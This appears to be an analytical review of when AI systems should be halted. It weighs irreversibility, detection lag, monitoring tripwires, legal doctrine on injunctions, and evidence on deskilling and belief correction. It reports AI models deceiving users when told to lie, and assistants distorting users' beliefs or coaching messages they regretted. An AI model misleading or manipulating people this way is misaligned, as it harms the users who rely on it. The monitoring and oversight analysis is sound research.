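A harm crosses the baseline only if it meets all three conditions. Governments should then require precautions in the design of systems, such as human oversight that auditors can trace and labels that show where content came from, rather than relying on penalties and repairs. Permanent but local harms lead instead to strict liability, meaning the company pays whether or not it was careless. If the harm comes from AI doing its intended job, as when automation replaces clerical workers, it is a matter for economic policy. Much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear would presumably also be left to economic policy and never trigger a halt.

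The pension swaps probably stay below the baseline. They are hard to undo after 30 days, and they might damage trust if members began to doubt every letter from the fund. But they do not spread faster than a correction can, because the fund has every member's phone number. An AI-written rumour that the government was about to abolish guaranteed pensions could meet all three conditions if it spread between friends and many of them never saw the correction.

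The weak point of Duseja's definition is its time limit. Harm counts as effectively irreversible if restoration is not feasible within "governance-relevant time horizons", which could mean the 30 days a member has to cancel or the ten years a legislature might take to repair a pension system. The diffusion variable is more useful for a halt condition because it compares the speed of the harm with the speed of correction, and an operator can estimate both.

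### Three hundred pension members

In a simple version of the pension example, four members a day act on the wrong advice, and each has 30 days to cancel. The fund finds the fault after 75 days and stops the assistant that day. By then 300 members have signed. The 180 who signed in the first 45 days have lost the right to cancel, but the fund can still help the other 120. If its notices take ten days to arrive, another 40 members lose that right, leaving 80 the fund can help.

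Let $n$ be the number of people who act each day and $D$ the detection lag. As before, $w$ is the restoration window, but $c$ now covers only the notices, because the fund has already confirmed the fault by day $D$. The number who can no longer go back is

$$L = n \times \max(0,\; D + c - w).$$

| Fault found after | People affected | Lost if notices arrive at once | Lost if notices take ten days |
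|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 days | 120 | 0 | 40 |
| 45 days | 180 | 60 | 100 |
| 75 days | 300 | 180 | 220 |

If the fund had found the fault within 20 days, everyone affected could still have cancelled, although the first people to sign would have heard on their last day to do so. At £60,000 per affected member, the ten-day delay in the 75-day case costs members £2.4 million.

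Someone who reviewed only the newest file would find a reversible harm on each of those 75 days. But after the first window closes, the harm to four more people becomes irreversible each day, and no day looks worse than the one before. Someone who reviewed the whole group would see the loss much earlier.

The table assumes that everyone has the full 30 days, but the member in the earlier example had only 12. If that were typical and notices still took ten days, the fund would have two days to find the fault.

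### A tripwire that needs no count of harm

Nobody is lost as long as $D$ is no greater than $w - c$, here 20 days. The fund can set its tripwire on the detection lag itself and check it before anyone has signed. If it reviews the assistant's answers once a quarter, a fault that begins just after a review could go undetected for about 90 days. That exceeds the 20-day limit, so the fund should not let the assistant answer questions about swaps until it reviews more often. The tripwire would also go off if the reviewer later left and nobody took over.

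The fund can estimate the lag from how many answers it reads. Suppose a fault affects one answer in 20. If a reviewer reads one randomly chosen answer a day, there is a 36% chance of seeing no faulty answer in 20 days. Reading five a day cuts that to about 0.6%. The estimate holds only if the reviewer would recognise the mistake, and a missing fact is easy to overlook. A better check would be to add some known mistakes to the answers under review and time how long the reviewer takes to find them.

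In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) considered detection delay as a criterion for which AI incidents need an international response. They left it out because it is a property of the monitoring, not the incident. That is reasonable for grading incidents that someone has already noticed. The same property is an advantage in a halt condition, because the fund can act on a weakness in its monitoring before there is any incident to grade.

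But the rule needs a window of known length. A swap form has one, and a habit or a belief usually doesn't.

### When no event marks the crossing

Capability tests miss gradual changes in belief, and checks on single answers may too. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is kind, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer could approve them all. But over many sessions the assistant keeps confirming the same story, and other explanations become harder to consider. Li, Jiang and Liu offer this as a possible pattern and do not claim that all assistants produce it.

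Measurements of real conversations suggest that such patterns are rare per conversation but common in total. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. Even at a rate of one in 2,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 50,000 such conversations daily. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next.

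Sharma and colleagues also found that, in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential for such problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They do not know why, and a change in who gave ratings could explain it. Users rated the conversations with this potential more favorably than average, so a tripwire based on complaints could easily miss them.

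Supporters of the population view concede that they cannot yet say at what point harm becomes irreversible. Kasirzadeh leaves the choice of critical thresholds to later work, and Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points among their open research questions. Without a threshold, an operator can always argue that the latest small change is not the one that makes the harm irreversible.

The most practical reply comes from finance. Gomez and colleagues call lasting, low-level harms across a large population "standing conditions". Such a harm would permanently trigger a rule based on its existence, but would never trigger one that waited for a distinct incident. Banks face the same problem with fraud, which never stops, so they set a tolerance and escalate when losses exceed it. For AI, Gomez and colleagues propose agreeing on categories of harm, monitoring them continuously, and responding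 to abnormal changes in their rate, severity or distribution.

This avoids finding the exact point of no return, but a tolerance based only on change has two gaps. It would miss the pension fault if four members a day had been signing since launch, because the rate would never have changed. It can also miss slow growth. If the tripwire is a 20% rise over the previous quarter, harm that grows by 19% a quarter will double in a year without setting it off. The operator can close both gaps by adding a fixed upper limit and comparing each quarter with the original baseline.

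### When many systems share the cause

When a harm is spread across a population, it is often impossible to tell which system caused what. A pension member may have asked the fund's assistant, checked with a public chatbot and read an AI-written article. Slower changes are even harder to attribute. Li and colleagues point out that if a user becomes more isolated, the assistant may have contributed, the user may have turned to it because they were already isolated, or both. An operator can use that doubt to justify keeping its system running.

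Grouping related cases answers part of this objection. Suppose ten funds use the same assistant, and there are four bad swaps a day across all of them. Each fund would have an average of 12 a month, which a busy office might not notice, but the company that sells the assistant would have 120 if the funds reported them. EU rules on digital resilience already require banks and other financial firms to add up related computer incidents that have the same root cause.

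Gomez and colleagues include such grouping among their eight criteria, which they tested on ten incidents and variations of them. In one incident, users made sexualised images of people without their consent with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The assessors could not usefully answer whether the harm would have happened without the AI when they looked at single interactions. Once they treated the images as one cluster, the incident qualified for escalation.

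They report the same result for psychological harm from chatbots, but this finding is less convincing. They cite OpenAI's estimate that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, but that number includes people whose problems have nothing to do with ChatGPT. Neither this case nor the Grok case reached the required severity in any single category when they used numerical scales, so the decision to escalate seems to have depended on judgment.

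Grouping also requires data that no single company has. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, write that providers would need shared definitions and agreements to exchange data. Shared data would still miss cases like the state-run influence campaigns that left no trace in any developer's systems and that only intelligence agencies and journalists found. Grouping by root cause will also do little to address gradual disempowerment, because thousands of different systems may contribute to it without sharing a fault.

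### Halting one product among many

A correct alarm may achieve little if people move to another system. Suppose the fund halts its assistant, and 80% of the members who would have signed ask a public chatbot that leaves out the same information, then sign anyway. The halt then prevents 0.8 bad swaps a day instead of four. The fund could prevent more by also putting a correct comparison of the two options on the form, where members would read it whichever system they had asked.

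The problem is worse when competition drives the change. Kulveit and colleagues accept that limits on AI will be much less effective if only some countries adopt them. The most powerful economies might then be the ones whose people have the least influence. The researchers expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, though a stopgap can be useful if people use the time to find something better.

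International escalation is the main answer to this objection. Under Gomez and colleagues' framework, three kinds of event go straight to international coordination without proof of harm: a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and a developer's loss of control over a system. They borrowed the idea from the World Health Organization, which requires countries to report any case of smallpox. Gomez and Machado stress that escalation has to happen while there is still time to contain the problem, and waiting for confirmed harm can take too long.

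The framework has a separate criterion for irreversible harm that crosses borders. Assessors ask in turn whether anyone can contain the harm, regain control of the system, restore the technology, and restore society. The last two questions need separate answers because, as in the pension case, the fund can correct its assistant in an afternoon while 220 members still cannot get their pensions back.

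Escalation alerts other governments and companies to a problem, but the criteria do not oblige any of them to stop a system. A national regulator receiving the alert would still need its own halt condition. For the pension fault, the regulator could order every fund that uses the assistant to suspend answers about swaps and extend the cancellation period. This would help members whom a halt at one fund could not reach.

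## The view that irreversibility is the wrong trigger

Economists, judges and writers on accumulating risk disagree about what makes a harm irreversible, but they all treat irreversibility as a reason to stop. Sceptics doubt that it helps an operator much in deciding when to stop. They argue that every loss is permanent under some description and that a halt can cause permanent losses too. Their argument comes mainly from environmental policy and from the law of injunctions, where American judges have used a similar trigger for more than two centuries, so applying it to AI halts is an inference.

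### Every loss is permanent under some description

Time runs in one direction, so nobody can fully undo any loss. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. A government that builds a road in May can remove it later, but it can't use the land for anything else that May. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) uses examples like these to show that any act is irreversible if it is described narrowly enough.

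Suppose a pension member signs an agreement to swap her guaranteed pension, then cancels it five days later. She has fully recovered if the fund describes the harm as the loss of that pension, but she never will if it describes the harm as five days of worry and an afternoon of paperwork. An operator that wants to keep its system running can choose the broader description, which makes the harm reversible.

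A definition that requires a return to an equivalent position, rather than the original one, mostly avoids this problem. The member has her pension back, and few people would say an afternoon of paperwork leaves her in a different position. But the fund then has to decide which differences are too small to matter, and that is a judgment about severity. Sunstein gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth, which is irreversible even though nobody thinks wisdom teeth need special protection.

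Permanent harm can also be less severe than temporary harm. For example, one faulty update might permanently erase every member's display settings, while another delays 2,000 pensions by two months before the fund pays them in full with interest. A rule based only on permanence would stop the system for the first update but not the second. The rule might cover the delay if it led to evictions, which are hard to reverse, but the fund would discover those only by finding out how badly the delay hurt people, which means measuring severity.

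Sunstein considers the possibility that irreversibility is only an aspect of severity. Pollution that kills 200 people is worse than pollution that makes 200 people ill, partly because death is irreversible. If so, a special principle for irreversible harm is just part of a general principle about serious harm.

### Irreversible losses on both sides

A rule against irreversible loss can also forbid every available option. Countries that burn less fossil fuel may depend more on nuclear power, which carries irreversible risks of its own. Similarly, Farber (2012) argues in *Uncertainty* that, for new technologies, the precautionary principle implies that too much regulation is better than too little, but that too much can do more damage to public health or welfare.

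Some American appeals courts used to presume that environmental damage was irreparable and normally warranted an injunction. They made an exception when the injunction would itself do irreparable damage, for example by keeping trucks off a logging road and leaving diseased trees to infect the surrounding forest.

The pension fund could face the same conflict. Suppose members have until April 5 to buy back missing years of contributions, and in late March the fund begins to suspect that its assistant is giving bad advice about swaps. If it switches the assistant off, some members will miss the deadline for good. If it leaves the assistant on, others may sign away their pensions. "Prevent irreversible harm" doesn't tell the fund what to do. (Blocking only the questions about swaps would, but not every system comes apart so neatly.)

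This defeats an absolute rule, but it doesn't show that the two sides are usually equal. Sunstein himself compares how likely and how large the losses are, and concludes that the irreversible losses from warming justify more irreversible spending to prevent it.

### What Sunstein keeps

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein proposed separate precautionary principles for irreversible harms and for catastrophic ones. In the 2008 essay, he builds on that article and asks what people could sensibly mean by "irreversible", since everything is irreversible in the literal sense. He finds two ideas worth keeping.

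One sense of irreversibility comes from the economists' idea of *option value*, that it can be worth paying extra to stay flexible until people know more. In this sense, any unrecoverable cost is irreversible. Buying office equipment is partly irreversible, because a firm can resell it only for much less than it paid.

The other idea, from environmental ethics, concerns *losses that nothing can replace*. People don't value a species in the way they value money, and no payment substitutes for it if it dies out. Sunstein says this does not make the species infinitely valuable. Parents, for example, take some precautions to protect their children and skip others, without thinking of a child as equivalent to a sum of money.

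Sunstein thinks option value fits climate change best, and irreplaceable loss fits extinction. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein 2010) extends the distinction to public health and medicine. The distinction matters for a halt condition because an error can involve one kind of loss without the other. The pension swap is mainly about option value, because the loss is financial and an audit would settle whether the assistant is at fault. Suppose instead that the assistant wrongly tells a member she can't retire before 66, so she keeps working through what turns out to be her husband's last year. No payment can replace that year. Once the fund has confirmed the error, it has nothing left to learn, so option value gives it no further reason to stop the assistant. It still has a very good reason to stop the assistant before anyone else is told the same thing.

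Neither idea supplies a threshold. The size of the option premium depends on the details of each case, and Sunstein says that no particular level of precaution follows from the idea of irreplaceable loss. That idea does rule out treating the lost year as something the fund can compensate for later.

Sunstein accepts that special precautions may be justified when restoration is impossible or very expensive, that buying flexibility often makes sense, and that cherished and distinctive things deserve particular attention. But he rejects the idea that irreversibility alone justifies strong precautions, and he doubts that a clear line separates reversible from irreversible harm.

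He adds some qualifications. Later generations will probably be richer and know more, which favours leaving some problems to them. The burden of keeping options open may fall mostly on people least able to bear it, just as a halt would most hurt members who can't pay a human adviser. Flexibility is also sometimes bad. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected to choose badly when he heard the Sirens. Similarly, an operator adopts a halt condition partly to give up the freedom that option value is supposed to protect.

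### The irreparable injury rule

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Under the *irreparable injury rule*, American courts are supposed to grant one only when money would not be an adequate remedy. Rendleman explains in *The Inadequate Remedy at Law Prerequisite for an Injunction* that money counts as inadequate if it is a less efficient, speedy and practical remedy than an injunction.

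The rule began as a way to divide work. In England, the ordinary courts mostly awarded money, and a separate official, the chancellor, could issue orders. A single chancellor could not hear everyone, so he turned away people whom the ordinary courts could help. Most American courts can now grant both remedies, so the original reason has disappeared, but judges still recite the rule.

*The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule*, which the legal scholar Douglas Laycock published as a paper (Laycock 1990) and then as a book (Laycock 1991), argues that reciting the irreparable injury rule makes almost no difference to who wins. The book draws on more than 1,400 cases. When judges want to issue a permanent injunction, they find that money is inadequate. In Laycock's words, "damages are never adequate unless the court wants them to be." When judges refuse, their real reasons are the interests of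 the defendant or of the legal system, such as hardship to the defendant or the difficulty of supervising the order.

In *Campbell Soup v. Wentz* (1948), for example, two farmers had agreed to sell Campbell their carrots for at most $30 a ton, then refused to deliver when the market price rose to $90. The appeals court agreed that Campbell could hardly find carrots of that variety anywhere else, so money was an inadequate remedy and the irreparability requirement was met. It still refused to order delivery, because the contract was too one-sided.

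Changes in the treatment of trespass also fit Laycock's argument. In 1823, the New York judge James Kent knew of no injunction issued merely for trespassing. Many lawyers now assume, not quite accurately, that a landowner can always get one, even though the harm from someone walking across a field is no harder to repair with money than it was then.

Most American specialists came to agree with Laycock, and a 2011 restatement of the law of restitution called the requirement "antiquated". Shreve (1992), in *The Premature Burial of the Irreparable Injury Rule*, was the first of some dissenters. Unlike most specialists, the Supreme Court has reinforced the special status of orders like injunctions. Bray (2015), in *The Supreme Court and the New Equity*, counts eleven decisions since 1999 in which it did so, and thinks it was broadly right. But Laycock's claim was about what determines results,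 and a court can insist on a rule without deciding its cases by that rule.

*Irreparable Harm from Patent Infringement* defends irreparability as a real economic feature of some harms, not merely a label judges apply when damages are hard to calculate. It cites Judge Randall Rader, who wrote in 2012 that being able to compute a sum does not always show that the harm is reparable. The lost year of retirement is an example.

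Laycock's evidence is weaker against halt conditions than it first appears, because he made an exception for preliminary injunctions, which a judge grants before the trial. He accepted that irreparability does affect these, partly because courts are reluctant to grant any remedy before they have decided who is right. Most AI halts are closer to a preliminary injunction than to a permanent one. The fund, for example, has to act on a complaint while the audit is still running.

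Even there, judges have sometimes not applied the requirement. Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, cites the law professors Mark Lemley and Eugene Volokh, who observed that courts in copyright cases had stopped applying their full test for preliminary injunctions and granted them to almost anyone who seemed likely to win.

### A sonar shutdown rule in the Supreme Court

The standard American test for preliminary injunctions comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), a U.S. Supreme Court case about something very like a halt condition. The U.S. Navy was training crews to find submarines with sonar off southern California, in waters with at least 37 species of marine mammals. It had tripwires to protect them. Crews reduced the sonar's power by 6 decibels if they detected an animal within 1,000 yards of a ship, reduced it by 10 decibels within 500 yards,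 and turned it off within 200 yards.

Environmental groups sued because the Navy had not prepared a full environmental impact statement. The trial judge ordered the Navy to reduce the sonar's power in certain water conditions and to turn it off whenever an animal came within 2,200 yards, which made the shutdown zone 121 times larger. The Navy challenged both requirements.

The Supreme Court held that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction must show four things:

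1. they are likely to win the case;
2. they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction;
3. the balance of hardship between the two sides favours them; and
4. the injunction is in the public interest.

The lower courts had held that a *possibility* of irreparable harm was enough if the rest of the case was strong. The Supreme Court called this standard too lenient. It held that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed any irreparable harm to the animals, so it struck down both requirements without deciding whether the harm was irreparable.

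*Winter* is therefore good evidence for the sceptics. The Court kept irreparable harm as a condition, made it harder to satisfy, and then decided the case by weighing the interests on both sides. It also recognised that delay could do lasting damage to the Navy. The Navy did not have to wait until it could no longer train enough sailors before asking for relief, because by then it might be too late.

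Requiring that harm be likely would suit an operator worried about false alarms, but it works poorly for new AI systems. The Court thought it relevant that the Navy had trained there for 40 years, and that this was not a new activity with completely unknown effects. An assistant launched last month may be such an activity. The Navy also stressed that nobody had documented a sonar injury in those waters. The environmental groups replied that beaked whales dive deep and spend little time at the surface, so the Navy might not see the injured ones. Similarly, a pension fund that receives no complaints about its AI assistant should be cautious about concluding that the assistant has harmed nobody.

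### Weighing each case

If weighing decides the cases anyway, an operator could drop the trigger and weigh openly. Judge Richard Posner put the courts' approach into a formula. A judge should grant a preliminary injunction if

$$P \times H_P > (1 - P) \times H_D,$$

where $P$ is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, $H_P$ is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses, and $H_D$ is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants the injunction. Each side of the formula is the expected cost of one kind of mistake.

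For a halt, $P$ can stand for the probability that the system is faulty and $H_D$ for the halting cost if it turns out to be sound. In the earlier example of the 40-day audit, there was a 20% chance that the assistant was leaving out the yearly rises, in which case members would lose £12 million before the audit ended. The left side is $0.2 \times 12 = 2.4$, so the fund should halt if doing so would cost less than £3 million, because $0.8 \times 3$ is also 2.4. (The earlier limit was £2.4 million because that calculation counted the halting cost whether or not the assistant was sound.)

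The Supreme Court did not attach a number to "likely". If it means more likely than not, then under a strict likelihood requirement the fund should keep the assistant running at a 20% chance of harm, even if halting would cost only £100,000. If the fund instead weighed the risk against the cost of halting, it would stop the assistant. It would also leave a system running if the harm was nearly certain but trivial, such as the erased display settings.

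Weighing, however, requires a probability, and sometimes nobody has one. Economists distinguish *risk*, where people can assign probabilities to the outcomes, from *uncertainty*, where they can't. In 2010, while BP was failing to stop an oil leak in the Gulf of Mexico, the Center for Progressive Reform, an American think tank, argued that cost-benefit analysis wrongly assumes technology can reverse every harm and science can supply all the numbers. The think tank preferred to err on the side of caution when the result of an action is unclear and may be serious and irreversible.

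An operator doesn't always need an exact probability. If halting the assistant would cost £600,000, the two sides of the formula are equal when $P$ is about 4.8%, or one in 21. The fund only needs to know whether the chance of a fault is above that, and one credible complaint with a saved transcript might be enough to show it. This doesn't work for a kind of failure nobody has seen before, where reasonable estimates might range from one in ten to one in ten thousand.

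Weighing also takes time. If the assistant is faulty and the fund spends five days debating the numbers, another 100 members will sign. The fund can avoid this by weighing in advance and writing the result down as a tripwire, such as two complaints about swaps that staff have checked against the logs. The Navy's distances worked that way, so when a sailor saw a dolphin 150 yards from the ship, the crew could turn off the sonar without first estimating the value of the exercise.

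### Irreversibility as one factor

Posner's formula still uses irreversibility, because it counts only irreparable harms, which it then weighs by size and probability. A loss that the court could remedy after the trial is not a reason to act before it. Likewise, swaps that members could still cancel when the audit ended were not a reason to act sooner.

Some recent legal scholarship gives it a similar role. Sunstein (2017), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, connects irreparable loss to paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. Brooks (2023) would replace the current test for preliminary remedies. He thinks a preliminary hearing is distinctive because the court will get to reconsider its decision, so the judge should weigh both the merits and how far each choice preserves that opportunity. He expects this to constrain judges more than the current test.

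An option can also be lost in practice while it is still physically possible to go back. In a 1989 case about a project in an unspoiled area, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, argued that officials are less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than one they have just begun. An injunction may therefore be needed before an environmental study is complete, or the study will come too late to change anyone's mind. A pension fund that has dismissed its telephone advisers will be similarly reluctant to switch off the AI assistant that replaced them.

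Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, argues that a preliminary injunction can protect the remedies a court may want to use later, preview its final decision, or bring that decision forward. These functions require different kinds of competence from the court, and a wrong prediction about who will win does more damage to some than to others. The distinction is also useful to an operator. The fund has to predict the audit's result if it stops the assistant because it expects the audit to find a fault, but if it stops the assistant because members are about to lose the right to cancel, it mostly needs to know when they signed, which it has on file.

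## Whether the effects of relying on AI last after the system stops

If the effects of relying on an AI system fade soon after someone corrects it or switches it off, an operator can halt it late without much lasting harm. If they persist, each day the problem goes undetected adds harm that a halt can't repair. How long effects last seems to depend on their kind. Doctors who are used to AI may search less carefully without it, but the one trial that tested doctors after AI was removed found no clear loss. A thorough correction can dispel false beliefs within minutes, but the actions people took because of them often aren't reversed. Little is known about how long errors survive in documents and code.

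### Skills: endoscopists in Poland

Colonoscopy is a good place to look for lost skill because many clinics already measure how well doctors perform it. Doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and a higher rate is associated with fewer later cancers. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the doctor's screen.

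Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience. If AI caused the whole drop, these doctors missed adenomas in about 39 of the 648 patients that they would have found before.

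The researchers suspect that people who expect help become less motivated and less focused when they have to manage without it. In an earlier experiment, doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on.

Other explanations are possible. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, noted that the study had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the endoscope. Doctors do most of their searching during withdrawal, and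 a crowded schedule could easily shorten that search.

One of the study's results supports the critics. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% they found before the AI was introduced. In randomised trials, AI usually raises the rate, so something else, such as workload or a different mix of patients, may have lowered detection both with and without AI. However, the gap between 25.3% and 28.4% could be chance, and worse habits could also affect examinations with AI. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, so the growths doctors missed were probably mostly the less dangerous ones.

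In a letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the result but interpret it differently. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can pay more attention to other parts, such as exposing more of the bowel lining. They call this skill reallocation, and argue that it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI off. The Polish researchers replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

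For halt conditions, the study's main limitation is that the centres never withdrew the AI, and the doctors still used it on other days. The study therefore measured a possible loss of skill while a system was running, and doesn't show how long such a loss would last after a halt.

### Skills after the AI was gone

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a halt. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

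| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6 doctors) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7 doctors) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once the AI is gone.

That is plausible, but the trial supports it less strongly than the table suggests. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval on the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The trial's measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, which may account for much of the Polish fall. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could hide a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

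More importantly, the experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The trial did not test anyone's unassisted performance during the AI phase, so it can't show whether skills declined and then recovered or never declined at all.

A Japanese study followed doctors for longer without removing the AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,356 patients examined with AI at one hospital between 2021 and 2023 with the same number of similar patients examined there without it. Detection without AI did not decline over the three years, and doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving. The study was not randomised and involved 53 endoscopists, according to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Ordinary practice over three years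 could also have made up for some lost skill.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found that only the Polish study provided direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills after exposure to AI.

### How much recovery time matters for skills

Suppose that AI does leave doctors worse at working alone, and that the gap halves every $h$ days after a halt. If doctors miss adenomas in $m$ extra patients a day at the moment of the halt, the total number of extra patients affected afterwards is

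$$M = \frac{m \times h}{\ln 2}.$$

The four Polish centres together did about 15 colonoscopies a day once they had AI, so a gap of 6 percentage points would affect about 0.9 extra patients a day. After the halt, about 40 patients would be affected if the gap halved every 30 days, and about 480 if it halved every year. Nobody has measured this half-life, $h$. In the Norwegian trial, the experienced doctors' last phase came about four months after their AI phase on average, so the results fit either a gap that closes within four months or no gap at all.

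Halting later increases this total only if the loss of skill is still growing. If doctors stop losing skill after the first three months, halting after a year leaves the same problem as halting after four months. The Polish study compared only two periods, so it doesn't show whether the loss keeps growing.

Patients probably have a long restoration window, because an adenoma usually takes years to become cancer and a clinic could examine people again. But the clinic first has to notice that its doctors are finding fewer adenomas. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4% at the usual significance level, it needs about 820 unassisted colonoscopies before the change and 820 after. The Polish centres averaged about 160 each in three months, so a single centre would take around 15 months to collect the second set, and the four together would take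 about four months.

The detection rate could also be the wrong tripwire. A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI than with it. The letter suggests that AI may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, a clinic's overall detection rate could rise while its examinations prevented fewer cancers.

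### Beliefs after a correction

People often keep using a false claim after being told it is false, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reviews this research and explains that a bare correction leaves a gap in people's understanding, and that corrections work better when they fill the gap with another explanation. For example, a pension member who hears only that "the assistant made an error" may keep planning as if her old pension would have stayed at £12,000 a year. She is more likely to change her plans if the fund tells her that it would have grown to about £18,700 a year by the time she was 80.

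*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people recover from an AI's false claims. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers had told the model to argue for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. Participants it had misled then had a second conversation, in which an AI rebutted every false claim from the first.

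The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. When the model argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The correction then lowered it by 19.2 points, to significantly below its starting level. In the second experiment, with 814 participants and the ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and the correction lowered it by 15.4. One participant's confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10% after the correction.

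This is the best evidence that relying on an AI need not have a lasting effect on what people believe. The correction took one conversation, but it had advantages that a real one would lack. It came straight after the false claims, before anyone had acted on them or repeated them to friends. It dealt with each person's own conversation, and participants couldn't avoid it. The pension fund's letter would arrive weeks later, and many members wouldn't read it.

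The experiments also measured what people said they believed, while research on continued influence partly concerns whether a claim still affects people's reasoning after they have accepted that it is false. A member could correctly tell the fund that her old pension had yearly rises and still feel that £250,000 was a generous offer. Costello and colleagues also found that arguing for one conspiracy theory increased belief in others that nobody had mentioned. A correction aimed at one claim might not affect belief in the others.

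Participants rated the model that misled them as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against the theory, and their trust in AI went up. An operator relying on their complaints would therefore have had little warning.

Checking the model's claims would have worked better. The researchers had another AI fact-check 95,707 statements from the first three experiments. In the first experiment, 26.5% of the checkable claims supporting conspiracy theories were clearly false, compared with 11.8% of those opposing them. An operator could run such a check on the day of the conversation, leaving time to correct false claims before many people had acted.

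This would still miss some misleading answers. In the third experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. The share of clearly false claims in favour of conspiracy theories fell to 5.9%, but belief in them still rose by 4.6 points, about a third as much as in the first experiment. The pension assistant's answer had the same character, since everything it said was true and it left out the rises. (A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to argue for conspiracy theories. That helps with deliberate deception, but not with honest mistakes.)

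### Decisions that people regretted

Correcting a belief doesn't undo what someone did while they held it. Sharma and colleagues also searched their 1.5 million Claude conversations, all from one week in December 2025, for signs that users had acted and suffered for it. One model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a second rated the rest for their potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Where that potential was moderate or severe, the second model also looked for evidence that the distortion had happened, such as a user's regret. On a test set, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this agreement is weaker than it sounds because the scale has only four levels.

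Signs of regretted or similarly misaligned actions appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270. In one group of about 50, users had sent love interests, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some described being blocked or rejected.

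Signs that users had adopted a false belief were more common, appearing in about 720 conversations (0.048%). Some users had ended relationships, relocated or confronted people they thought were conspiring against them. Most of them still held the belief at the end of the conversation.

These two groups show why how quickly people recognise a mistake is a poor guide to whether anyone can reverse it. The people who regretted their messages did so within minutes, but the messages had already arrived. Those who left their partners may have had weeks to go back but saw no reason to.

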